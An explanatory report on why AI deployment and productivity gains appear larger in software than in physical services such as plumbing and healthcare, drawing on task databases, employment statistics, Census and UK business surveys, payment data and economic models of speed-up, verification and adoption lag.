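# Where AI Is Deployed in the Economy, and Why Software Gains More Than Physical Services

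## What it means for AI to be deployed, and how the sectors are compared

Businesses have adopted artificial intelligence unevenly since chatbots reached the general public in late 2022. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a vast body of text to read and write prose and code. Software developers adopted these tools early and use them heavily. Plumbers, nurses and home carers use them less, or mostly for paperwork. The usual explanation is that software development has text as both its input and its output, while physical services (work done on bodies, buildings or objects on site) require someone to be present. The size of the difference, and whether this explanation accounts for it, depend a good deal on what one measures.

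Take two firms in the same town, each with ten people. One writes booking and billing software and sells it to tradespeople. It has five developers, a designer, two people in sales and customer support, an office manager and the founder. The other is a plumbing company with seven plumbers, a dispatcher who answers the phone and sends out the vans, a bookkeeper, and an owner who prices the larger jobs. Both are invented, but their work is ordinary, and a language model bears on it roughly like this:

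| | A language model can do | A language model can help with | A language model cannot touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Routine code and tests; fixes for clearly described bugs; user guides; replies to common support questions | Designing a new feature; working out what customers want; reviewing code before release; preparing a sales pitch | Replacing a dead router; visiting a customer |
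| Plumbing company | Taking bookings; appointment reminders; invoices; job notes from a plumber's dictation | Pricing a job; planning a pipe layout; checking the building code; narrowing down a fault from a photograph | Shutting off the water; cutting and joining pipe; opening a wall; clearing a drain; pressure-testing the result |

The last column is almost empty for the software company but includes most of the plumbers' working day. The plumbing company still has plenty of tasks in the first column. The border between "do" and "help with" depends partly on how much risk the owner will accept. An owner who lets a model send a $90 invoice unread may want to read the quote for a new boiler room before it goes out.

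The first column has grown because models now do more than answer questions. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It takes a step, such as opening a file, running a program or filling in a web form, then uses the result to choose the next one. At the software company, an agent can take a bug report, find the faulty code, change it, run the tests and submit the change for review. By late 2026, the strongest agents often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled developer a day. At the plumbing company, an agent can rearrange the calendar, chase an unpaid bill and order a replacement valve. It cannot fit the valve, because that takes a robot with arms, sensors and a control system that can cope with a wet, cramped cupboard. Robotics is a separate technology with its own costs and pace of development, even where robot makers borrow methods from language models.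 The need for a body that can sense, move and handle things where the work happens is called embodiment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives pruning trees and operating farm machinery as examples of tasks beyond AI's reach. It also gives representing clients in court, where the obstacle is not physical.

### From using AI to gaining by it

*Adoption* means that a firm or worker uses AI at all, as recorded in a survey, payment record or usage log. If the owner of the plumbing company asks a chatbot once a fortnight to soften a letter to a difficult customer, the owner can truthfully answer "yes" on a survey, and so can the software founder whose developers have a coding assistant open all day. *Deployment* means that AI does part of the regular work of the business, beyond trials and occasional use. In this example, the software company has deployed AI, while the plumbing company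 has only adopted it.

A yes-or-no question can also fail to capture AI use. Suppose the software company builds a model into its booking product, and the model proposes the order of each day's visits. The plumbing firm that bought the product now relies on AI every morning, but its owner may not know this and may answer "no".

In *automation*, AI or a robot does a task in place of a person. In *augmentation*, AI helps a person who still does, directs or checks the task. Both the software company and the plumbing company can use AI in either way. If the plumbing company hands its night-time calls to a voice agent that books visits with nobody listening, it has automated a small part of its work. If the software company's developers let a model draft every function and then read each line before it goes in, they have augmented nearly all of their work. Anthropic's measure of how far AI use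 has reached into each occupation gives automated use full weight and augmentative use half, which suits its purpose of identifying jobs at risk of displacement. These weights don't show which kind of use saves more time.

A *gain* is a measured improvement in output, time, cost or quality, and nothing described so far guarantees one. The voice agent may book every night-time call, but if the plumbers have no free slots for three weeks, the company completes no more jobs than before. The developers may produce code in half the time, then spend the hours they saved checking it. The size of a gain also depends on where it is measured. Finishing a function by noon instead of evening is a gain on that task, but the company gains only if the product ships sooner, costs less or works better. The same tool may therefore have a large measured effect on a single task and a small one on the whole firm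 in the same month.

### Tasks, occupations and sectors

To compare occupations, researchers need a list of the tasks people do in each one. In the United States, they mostly start from O*NET, a database that the Department of Labor sponsors. The current release, O*NET 31.0, has 18,838 task statements covering some 900 occupations, or about twenty for each. Its *Task Statements* file marks each task as core or supplemental and records how many people in the job supplied information about it. Separate ratings cover importance, relevance and frequency. A researcher can then judge whether a language model could do each task or speed it up, and average the answers into a score for the occupation.

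O*NET OnLine's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* lists thirty tasks. Six are done on paper or a screen: drawing up pipe systems, planning layouts, reading blueprints and codes, selecting pipe sizes and materials, estimating costs, and keeping records. Another is directing helpers. The remaining twenty-three need someone at the pipe, and the two rated most important are shutting off the supply and installing underground piping. Among survey respondents, 86% use their hands continually or almost continually, and 64% get into cramped spaces or awkward positions at least once a week.

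O*NET OnLine lists seventeen tasks for software developers. They involve hardly any manual work, and 95% of respondents report sitting continually or almost continually. Only two or three of the tasks are mainly about writing or changing software. Six are about dealing with people: conferring with engineers and managers, consulting customers, supervising staff, and training users. A model can help a developer prepare for a customer meeting, but somebody still has to find out what the customer will pay for.

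Task lists like these describe work only roughly. Counting every task equally would make paperwork a fifth of a plumber's job, or six tasks out of thirty, which few plumbers would recognise, so Anthropic weights each task by the share of working time it takes. The lists also go out of date. The developer's list includes conferring with "data processing or project managers" but not supervising AI agents, which is now an ordinary part of the job. Each list also covers a single occupation, while a firm employs several. The plumbing company's dispatcher and bookkeeper work mostly with words and numbers, so a language model could do more for the company than the plumber's list suggests.

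Surveys of businesses usually classify them by sector instead. The US Census Bureau uses the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which the United States shares with Canada and Mexico. NAICS groups industries by how similar their production processes are, and officials review it every five years. It normally classifies establishments, which are single places of business, rather than whole companies. According to an older U.S. Department of Commerce guide to the economic census, statisticians assign each establishment to the industry of its principal activity. A company with several establishments can therefore appear in several industries.

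The classification does not separate digital from physical work, and since its 2022 revision it no longer distinguishes industries within retail or within information by their use of the internet. A shop that sells only online now falls in the same industry as a high-street shop that sells the same goods. The Census Bureau expects almost all its economic programmes to have switched to the new edition by the end of 2027, so until then two official tables may define industries slightly differently.

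A sector label also covers very different kinds of work. *Hospitals*, an industry profile from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives a preliminary figure of about 5.77 million hospital employees in July 2026. All of them count as healthcare, including billing clerks. *Hospitals (622)*, an old table of national figures from the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions, lists nearly 800,000 office and administrative staff in hospitals, more than 44,000 of them in billing and posting. A hospital that reports using AI may be using it to read scans or to seek payment from insurers.

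Software firms also employ a mix of occupations. In May 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 613,440 people at US software publishers. Of these, 47% had computer or mathematical jobs, 11% worked in sales and 8% in office support. Software developers made up 26% of all employees. Only 80 people were janitors, presumably because the firms use cleaning contractors whose staff are counted in another sector. The software sector's figures therefore leave out most of the physical work that software firms depend on, while healthcare's figures include hospitals' office work. As a result, a comparison by sector will make software look more digital than it is, and it can make AI use in healthcare look more closely tied to patient care than it is.

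Software publishers employ roughly one in ten developers. They had about 162,000 in 2022, while the whole economy had 1.69 million in 2025, and the difference in dates doesn't change the ratio much. Many of the other developers write custom software for clients or work at banks, manufacturers and hospitals.

### How many people do each kind of work

Counting jobs by occupation shows what work people do more clearly than counting by sector. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which covers 155.5 million US jobs in May 2025.

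| Occupational group | Jobs (millions) | Share of all jobs | Mean hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 5.26 | 3.4% | $57.73 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 9.82 | 6.3% | $52.26 |
| Healthcare support | 7.90 | 5.1% | $19.62 |
| Personal care and service | 3.26 | 2.1% | $19.74 |
| Construction and extraction | 6.43 | 4.1% | $31.42 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 6.09 | 3.9% | $30.44 |

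The five groups below the first row add up to about 33.5 million jobs, or 21.5% of the total, more than six times the number in computer occupations. Home health and personal care aides, the largest single occupation in the country with 4.3 million jobs, are counted under healthcare support, not personal care. The shares barely changed between 2024 and 2025. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data tables for the overview of May 2024 occupational employment and wages*, healthcare support was at 4.8% and every other group was within a tenth of a percentage point of its 2025 share.

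The count leaves out the self-employed and workers whom households employ directly, so it misses many plumbers and private carers. It also includes some people who don't work with their hands, such as radiologists, who count as healthcare practitioners but spend much of the day reading images on a screen.

If AI saved a tenth of working time in computer occupations, it would free about as many hours as a 1.6% saving across the other five groups, assuming similar hours per job. Weighting the hours by pay raises that 1.6% to about 2.7%, because an hour of a developer's time costs more than an hour of a care aide's. A gain in physical services could therefore be too small for workers to notice and still be worth as much to the economy as a conspicuous gain in software.

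### Two claims, not one

The common view that AI favours software over physical services combines two separate claims. The first is that more firms and workers use AI in software than in plumbing, nursing or home care, and that AI does more of their regular work. The second is that the measured gains from using AI are also larger in software.

Evidence that a sector uses AI does not by itself show that the sector gains from it. Surveys and usage logs would look the same if every developer kept an assistant open all day and shipped nothing sooner. A plumbing company that loses a third of its calls to voicemail and has idle vans might gain more from one voice agent than a software company gains from all its coding assistants, yet it would hardly appear in a usage log.

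Either claim could also be true for reasons that have little to do with embodiment. Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills and passing prescription details to pharmacies, which does not require a robot. Researchers had judged that a language model alone could make this task at least twice as fast, and Anthropic agrees, but it has not observed Claude doing it. Anthropic lists several hurdles that can hold back such uses, including legal constraints, the need for particular software, and steps at which a human has to verify the result.

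## Why theory predicts faster gains where work is digital

Economists and AI researchers have several explanations for why AI should help a software company more than a plumbing company, and only some of them depend on the plumber's need to be on site. AI may be able to help with more of a programmer's work than a plumber's. It may also help more where people can easily check its output, sell one improvement to many customers, or undo a mistake. Software has all of these advantages, so comparing it with plumbing cannot show how much each one matters. Work that has some of the advantages but not others is more informative, such as screen work that is hard to check or physical work in which mistakes are easy to undo.

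### How much of the day AI can reach

Economists who study automation usually start from tasks. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) took a "machine's-eye" view of work, dividing it into tasks such as moving an object or performing a calculation, and asked which ones a computer could perform. At the time, these were "routine" tasks, for which a programmer could write explicit rules. Autor and his colleagues predicted that computers would replace people in routine tasks and make people who did nonroutine tasks more productive, so industries with a lot of routine work would invest most in computers as prices fell. US data from 1960 to 1998 fitted this account. From the 1970s on, workers did less routine work and more analytical and interpersonal work, and the shift was strongest in industries that were computerising quickly.

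The line between routine and nonroutine work has since moved. Autor and colleagues counted driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque as nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules. Machines now do both by learning from examples. The same paper credits the economist Herbert Simon, in a footnote, with an observation that has held up better, that a controlled environment can substitute for flexibility. A fairly rigid machine can fit a windscreen if every car arrives in the same position. Developers can reproduce a program's environment almost exactly, whereas the cupboards a plumber works in differ from house to house. Robots also struggle with movements that people find easy, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox. Physical automation should therefore reach factories and warehouses well before it reaches homes.

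Later work turned the task approach into a general account of output and jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, stressed that technology creates tasks for people as well as taking them away. Supervising AI agents is a recent example of such a new task. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated the economy-wide gain by multiplying the share of tasks AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks.

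The same reasoning works for one person. Suppose a job takes T hours, AI helps with a share s of them, and that part now goes k times faster. The unaffected part still takes (1 − s)T hours and the affected part takes sT/k. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k).

If AI makes 70% of a programmer's 40-hour week five times faster, those 28 hours shrink to 5.6 and the week's work takes 17.6 hours, a speed-up of about 2.3 times. A plumber who also works 40 hours might use AI only for paperwork and planning, which take up 15% of the week. If AI makes those tasks five times faster, 6 hours shrink to 1.2 and the week's work takes 35.2 hours, a speed-up of about 1.14 times. The 70% and 15% shares are assumed for illustration.

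| How much faster the affected part goes | Programmer (s = 0.7) | Plumber (s = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.54 | 1.08 |
| 5 times | 2.27 | 1.14 |
| 20 times | 2.99 | 1.17 |
| No limit | 3.33 | 1.18 |

The bottom row shows the ceiling, 1/(1 − s). The plumber is already close to it, so a better language model adds almost nothing, while the programmer could still gain a lot. If this mechanism dominates, the gap between them should widen as models improve. The plumber's figure should not rise much until a robot or a reorganisation of the job lets AI help with more of the day's work.

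The idea of such a ceiling comes from computer engineering. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that running many processors in parallel would not make computers vastly faster. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing runs were data-management "housekeeping" that seemed to have to happen in sequence. He thought engineers might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it by two-thirds, so he put the limit at five to seven times the speed of a single processor. His paper contains no equations, and the formula is a later restatement.

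The size of the gap depends heavily on the programmer's s, and 0.7 is far too high if AI only writes code. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) describes a hypothetical chip-design project in which producing the design code takes 20% of the time. Making that stage twenty times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.235, and even producing the code instantly would raise that to only 1.25. A programmer whose work was sped up to the same extent would gain barely more than the plumber. Since writing code is only a small part of O*NET's task list for developers, a large gap requires AI to speed up specification, debugging and testing as well.

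The formula also assumes a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies it to people working with AI agents, notes an old reply to Amdahl, that people can use the extra capacity to do more instead of finishing sooner. This too favours software. A developer with spare hours can write the tests and features that nobody had time for, and AI will speed up much of that work. The plumber can spend the 4.8 spare hours on another repair, but most of that repair is pipework, which AI doesn't speed up.

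The remaining tasks can also change. Autor and colleagues point out that cash machines took over much of a bank teller's job although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. Similarly, a builder who orders factory-made bathrooms removes hours of pipework from the site without needing a robot that can do it there.

Adding up hours can also mislead because one bad step may spoil the rest. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, assume that task qualities multiply to determine output, and that a worker who hands one task to a machine uses the freed time to do the others better. A plumber who no longer writes invoices may then complete the same number of repairs but have fewer call-backs, and a study that counted only repairs would find no gain. Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that scores that average AI exposure across tasks will overstate how much work AI displaces.

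The order of tasks also affects how much AI helps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. When AI can do several consecutive steps, a person can hand them all over and check only the final output, whereas scattered steps each need separate instructions and a separate check. The paper compares a lecturer, whose research, slides and examples form one block of preparation, with a tutor, who alternates between such work and quick exchanges with the student. At the software company, one chain might run from a bug report through the fix and its tests to a written summary, while the plumber does screen work in short stretches between visits. Long chains require reliable models, though. If AI gets each step right 95% of the time and errors are independent, it completes four steps without a mistake about 81% of the time. At 80%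 per step, that falls to about 41%.

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined O*NET tasks with people's ratings of what AI could do and Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Among occupations with similar shares of suitable steps, AI carried out fewer of those steps when they were further apart. The test measured use rather than gains, and it relied on a GPT model's guess at the order of steps in each job. Still, it suggests why two occupations with the same theoretical exposure (the share of tasks that a language model could in principle do or greatly speed up) might use AI quite differently.

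### How cheaply someone can check the result

The formula above leaves out the time people spend checking AI's work. If checking takes a share c of the original hours, the speed-up falls to 1/(1 − s + s/k + c). Eight hours of checking a week would cut the programmer's speed-up from 2.3 to about 1.6, and 22.4 hours would eliminate the gain.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. They argue that the first widely used AI products did well in chat, images and short pieces of code because people could judge the output in seconds. A compiler rejects malformed code almost at once, and good automatic tests catch many other faults within minutes. A plumber can see straight away whether a repaired boiler lights, but a poor joint may not leak until winter, and someone has to go back to check. Judging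 whether a carer has bathed a frail patient well is harder still, because comfort and dignity matter as well as cleanliness.

Easy checking also helps companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that a task is easier to train on when people agree on what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and answers can be ranked from worse to better. Coding problems with thorough tests meet most of these conditions. Training a model on boiler repair in the same way would require many boilers or a very accurate simulator. Wei says faster iteration is why the digital world has progressed faster than the physical one.

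Wei goes further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei cites the benchmarks that AI has already mastered, but researchers tend to choose benchmarks because they are easy to score. Success on them is therefore weak evidence of how AI would do on tasks that are hard to score. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote for one of their evaluations.

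If checking is the main constraint, gains from AI should depend on how easily results can be checked, even among digital tasks or among physical ones. Whether a task requires physical work would not by itself explain these differences. A developer should gain more when fixing a bug that a test already catches than when deciding what a product ought to do. Wei notes that following someone else's program can take as long as writing it, so code without good tests loses much of its advantage. In the trades, AI should be more useful for finding an electrical fault, where a meter reading soon confirms or refutes a suggestion, than for predicting how a repair will hold up over ten years.

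Catalini and colleagues also give a reason to expect trouble in software. As agents take on longer jobs, the cost of producing work falls faster than the cost of judging it, so firms have an incentive to release work that nobody has properly checked. They may then spend the hours saved this year on repairs later, which a study lasting a few weeks would not detect.

### Copying an improvement and undoing a mistake

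Suppose the software company has 500 plumbing firms as customers and uses AI to build a feature that saves each of them ten minutes a day. Building the feature once saves the firms a total of about 83 hours a day. A plumber who learns to do a repair ten minutes faster saves ten minutes per repair, but cannot quickly pass the skill on to 500 other plumbers.

Economists call software nonrival because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of freely shared code. In the model, a developer pays a large cost up front, any number of people can then use the result, and some of them use it to write more software. AI that lowers the cost of building on existing code can therefore lead to more software, which gives developers more code to build on.

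Koren and colleagues also describe an opposing effect. Many people who maintain free software earn their living from the attention of users who read the documentation, report bugs and buy related products. When an AI agent picks the code, much of that attention disappears. The creator of Tailwind, a popular web-design toolkit, said that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people than ever were using it. One company's experience is weak evidence about the overall supply of free software, and Koren and colleagues find that the problem goes away in a version of their model where only professional developers use AI. Being able to copy software also brings gains only if people want it. Of roughly 125 million code repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, only about 10 million have ever received a "star" from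 a user.

Because software can be copied, the value of using AI to write it depends on how many customers it has. AI may save the same number of hours on a program for one bank as on a product for thousands of shops, but the hours saved on the product should be worth more. Much of the benefit may also be recorded in the customers' accounts. If a booking feature lets plumbers fit in one more visit a week, the gain is counted in the plumbing sector, although it began in software. Comparing the two sectors' productivity would then understate what AI had done for software development.

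How easily a mistake can be undone affects how much risk a firm will take. If letting AI act without review saves $20 of someone's time per task, and the AI makes a mistake once in every hundred tasks, skipping the review pays only if the average mistake costs less than $2,000. A wrong appointment reminder costs far less than that, while a burst pipe above a new kitchen can cost far more, even before legal liability. Software teams can keep the cost of a mistake low by releasing a change to a few users first and restoring the old version if it fails.

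Some software errors, however, cannot be undone, such as leaking a password or sending a payment to a thief. If reversibility matters, we would expect firms to use AI on the code for a web page sooner than on the controls for a payment system, even where both have good tests. We would also expect them to accept machines for physical jobs in which mistakes do little harm, such as mowing a lawn, before jobs such as lifting a patient.

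Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Desk*, interviewed twelve scientists who do hands-on lab and field work in subjects from nuclear fusion to primate behaviour. The scientists gave three reasons for keeping AI out of the physical part of their work: mistakes would do too much damage, the tools were hard to use in those settings, and AI lacked the feel for materials that comes with practice. For instance, a moment's inattention while making a fuel capsule can ruin months of work. Several of the twelve still used AI every day. The interviewees mostly wanted future tools to help them monitor experiments and keep records. The sample is small and consists of scientists, not tradespeople, and because the three obstacles occur together in their work, we cannot tell from the interviews which matters most.

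### Investment, delay and the case for an ordinary lag

Firms may also need time before a new tool raises their productivity. Before a voice agent can take bookings, the plumbing company has to tidy its price list, connect its calendar and decide which calls a person should still answer. If that takes 100 hours and the agent then saves five hours a week, the company needs twenty weeks to recover the time it spent. Its accounts record those hours as an expense but do not record the better-organised business as an asset. Measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

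Demirer and colleagues derive a similar pattern from the way firms arrange work. A slightly better model may change nothing until it is reliable enough for a firm to hand over a longer chain of steps and redesign people's jobs around it, so gains arrive in jumps. On this account, firms that have reorganised should do better than firms that have only bought the same tool, and disappointing early results in software would not mean that the tools have failed. But the same reasoning could be used to explain away any bad result. The J-curve would be a poor explanation if firms had used AI heavily for years, reorganised around it and still gained nothing.

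Delay could account for most of the difference between software and physical services. People who build AI tools are often programmers, so they had the skills and motive to build coding tools first, and their customers already worked on computers. A plumbing company may be going through the same process a few years later. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) separate the invention of a method from the development of products, their adoption by users and their spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the largest economic effects to take decades. They expect the longest delays where mistakes endanger people. Their example is a sepsis-prediction tool from the medical-records company Epic, which runs on a hospital's computers, so embodiment cannot be holding it back.

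Kapoor and colleagues restated the position in November 2026, after AI had progressed much faster than most forecasters expected. They accept that AI will transform the economy but still expect the speed of the transformation to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, AI may find candidate drugs quickly while clinical trials continue to take years. They think institutions can reform such bottlenecks, which would make today's gaps between sectors temporary.

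How long a lag lasts depends partly on whether AI skills carry over from one field to another. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate between Narayanan and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan argued that AI often has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations. Cotra asked what would happen if models learned general skills from games, code and simulations and then applied them where data is scarce. Narayanan agreed that this was worth watching for. Strong transfer would weaken the training advantage that software has because its output is easy to check, although a carer would still have to check on the patient.

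Plumbing companies may gain less from AI than software companies both because they adopt it later and because it can speed up less of their work. Even if every plumber adopted the best possible office tools tomorrow, the speed-up in the earlier example would be at most 1.18, so most of the gap in gains could remain after the gap in adoption closed. One can test the two explanations by comparing the same office task, such as chasing an unpaid invoice, in a plumbing company and a software company that have used AI for equally long. Under either explanation, the savings on that task should match. Savings across the whole business should also catch up if the plumbing company was merely late, but the firm-wide gap will remain if the pipework limits the gains.

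## What firms report and pay for, sector by sector

Surveys and payment records can roughly measure how far other sectors lag behind software in adopting AI. The largest source is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes how it draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and divides it into six panels. The Bureau contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questions every twelve weeks. Like the official job counts, the sample leaves out plumbers who work alone and carers whom households employ directly. It also excludes farms and government.

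The rates below come from answers that the U.S. Census Bureau collected in the two weeks to 3 May 2026. The healthcare rate is from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The other rates are from the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

| Sector | Share of firms that had used AI in the past two weeks |
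|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% |
| Health care and social assistance | 21.9% |
| All sectors | 19.8% |
| Retail trade | about 14% |

The information sector includes software publishers, but also broadcasters, film studios and phone companies. Many firms that write software to order belong instead to professional, scientific and technical services. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), put that sector's AI adoption rate at about 33% at the end of 2025. Both sectors are well above average. Even so, six in ten information firms did not report any AI use, and the information rate is less than three times the retail rate, a smaller gap than one would expect given how much a developer's work differs from a shop assistant's.

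The sector rates are rough estimates. Goldschlag, an economist who analysed the survey for the Economic Innovation Group, puts their standard errors at about 1 to 3 percentage points. With a standard error of 2 points, a rate of 22% has a 90% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 25%. The Bureau also counts companies that operate in several sectors in the national total but not in the sector rates, so a plumbing company that runs a bathroom shop could be missing from the construction rate. Multi-sector companies are often large, and large firms use AI more, so the sector rates are probably a little low.

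### Three versions of one question

Until the autumn of 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". On 17 November 2025 it began asking about use "in any of its business functions". Goldschlag reports that 10% of businesses nationally said they used AI under the old question in September, and 17.3% under the new one in November. A government shutdown interrupted the survey between those dates, so ordinary growth explains some of the rise, but at the previous year's pace it would have added less than one point in two months.

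The new question also changed how the sectors compare. Allen found that the reported rate of AI use rose by 10.6 points (47%) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing. Those figures imply that professional services went from about 23% to 33%, and manufacturing from under 5% to 12%. Professional services firms were almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI on the old question, but less than three times as likely on the new one.

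A plumbing company that used AI only to write its adverts should have answered "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one. A software company that wrote its code with AI could answer "yes" to both. The old question was therefore better for judging whether AI had reached a sector's main work, and the new one is better for judging whether firms use AI at all.

The Census Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces all three versions. To comply with an executive order, the Bureau now asks whether the business used "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. It also replaced examples such as "machine learning" with more familiar uses, including marketing, coding and customer service. Some firms could answer "no" because they don't recognize the new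 name, while others could answer "yes" because the clearer examples remind them of something they use.

So far the national series shows no obvious break. In Kent Applied's table, the rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. Consecutive surveys go to different panels, so the apparent pause in growth may only reflect differences between them. The two panels that have seen the new wording rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points from their previous surveys twelve weeks earlier, when their rates were 21.8% and 22.4%. Two other panels rose by only 1.9 and 1.7 points over the twelve weeks from April to early July, before the wording changed. Two surveys are too few to rule out a shift of a point or so, but there has been no jump like the one in November 2025.

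### Healthcare is above the average

Healthcare businesses are slightly more likely to use AI than US businesses overall, the opposite of what we would expect if hands-on work kept firms from adopting it. In the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 27.6% of healthcare and social assistance businesses reported using AI, against 24.6% of all US businesses. A three-point gap is within the normal noise for one sector in one survey, but the healthcare rate was above the national rate in all 26 surveys from November 2025 to early November 2026, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The lead appears to be shrinking. It was 2.9 points in the winter and 1.8 points from July to October in Kent Applied's twelve-week averages, and 0.4 and 0.3 points in the two surveys since the rewording.

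The comparison is partly with sectors such as retail, which lower the national average. Healthcare remains far below information and finance. Its rate also combines very different businesses. Kent Applied found that nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient providers. The healthcare figure excludes drug companies, which might have raised it, because the Bureau classes them as manufacturers.

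A clinic also counts as an AI user even if only one receptionist drafts letters with a chatbot. In a March 2026 Census Bureau household survey of 6,277 employed adults, health workers reported less AI use at work than people in other occupations. The largest adjusted difference was in generating ideas, followed by administrative work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026). So healthcare businesses can be slightly more likely than others to use AI somewhere, even while their staff use it less.

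### Where in the business firms use AI

Between November 2025 and February 2026 the Bureau added questions about what firms used AI for. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly one in ten of those it contacted. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. The figure was 32% when weighted by employment, so that a firm with 1,000 staff counted a hundred times as much as a firm with ten. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the figure reached 50% to 60%.

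Firms using AI applied it most often to sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Bonney and colleagues list production, distribution and sourcing among the functions where firms were least likely to use it. Production at a plumbing company or a care home is hands-on work, so if either reports using AI, it probably means office work such as writing a newsletter. At a software company, IT and production overlap heavily, so the same answer can mean that AI writes the product.

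Use was also narrow, and about 57% of users had AI in three or fewer functions. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that among firms using generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), 85% used it to write or edit documents and emails, but only 13% used it for coding. The coding figure is low partly because each firm counts once, so a café that asks a chatbot to describe its menu counts as much as a software company with 500 developers.

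Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms used AI solely to augment tasks. Tabarrok reports from the same survey that 44% of AI users said AI supplemented or enhanced an employee's work, 10% said it did a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it introduced a new task. These figures are compatible only if the 66% excludes the many firms that noticed no effect on tasks. Automation was therefore uncommon, and 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks had replaced only a small number. However, the share of such firms saying AI took over a large number of tasks has risen from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years.

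Even fewer firms reported effects on jobs: 2.0% said AI had reduced their total employment in the previous six months, and 2.3% said it had increased it. Firms that used AI in more functions tended to perform better commercially, but this may be because successful firms have more money and staff to try new tools.

Tabarrok reports that 64% of adopters changed nothing about the business in order to use AI, while 15% built new workflows and 15% trained existing staff. The firms that changed nothing have probably adopted AI without deploying it. If the theory is right that large gains come only after a firm redesigns its work, few adopters could have seen them yet.

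### What payments show

Ramp, a company that sells payment cards and expense software to businesses, estimates AI adoption from its customers' payments to AI companies. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of the businesses in Ramp's index paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The information sector had the highest rate, with finance and insurance close behind. Manufacturing came next, then retail, healthcare, construction, and accommodation and food services.

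The top and bottom of this list fit the common view, but the middle differs from the BTOS, which ranks healthcare above retail. Healthcare was also above manufacturing in the BTOS when the Bureau changed the question in late 2025. Ramp's retail and manufacturing customers may favor software more than is typical for their sectors. Healthcare and construction could also look low because the index misses AI built into other products, such as medical-records or scheduling software. It leaves out free tools too, and doesn't measure how much paying firms use what they buy.

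### Firms in Britain and executives in four countries

British businesses report a similar ordering of sectors, but higher rates of AI use. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April 2026. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that 32% used AI, up from 16% a year earlier. Information and communication led with 61%, followed by real estate with 45%, then finance and business services with 39% each. Real estate's product is entirely physical, but estate agents and letting agents spend much of their time on listings, contracts and messages from tenants, which a language model can help with.

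Businesses' reasons for holding back depended on how far they had got with adopting AI. Among non-adopters, 65% cited the lack of a clear business case or a proven return. Limited skills or understanding of what to use AI for was cited by 67% of businesses already using it and 78% of those planning to adopt it. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports that in the first wave of the research, in 2025, 71% of businesses could not identify a need for AI, a problem it associates especially with construction and retail.

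The share of British businesses calling AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38% in one year. Their work can hardly have become less physical that quickly, so better products and greater familiarity are more likely causes. This suggests that part of the adoption gap is a delay. A plumbing company that sees no need for AI may still be right, because a language model can speed up so little of its work.

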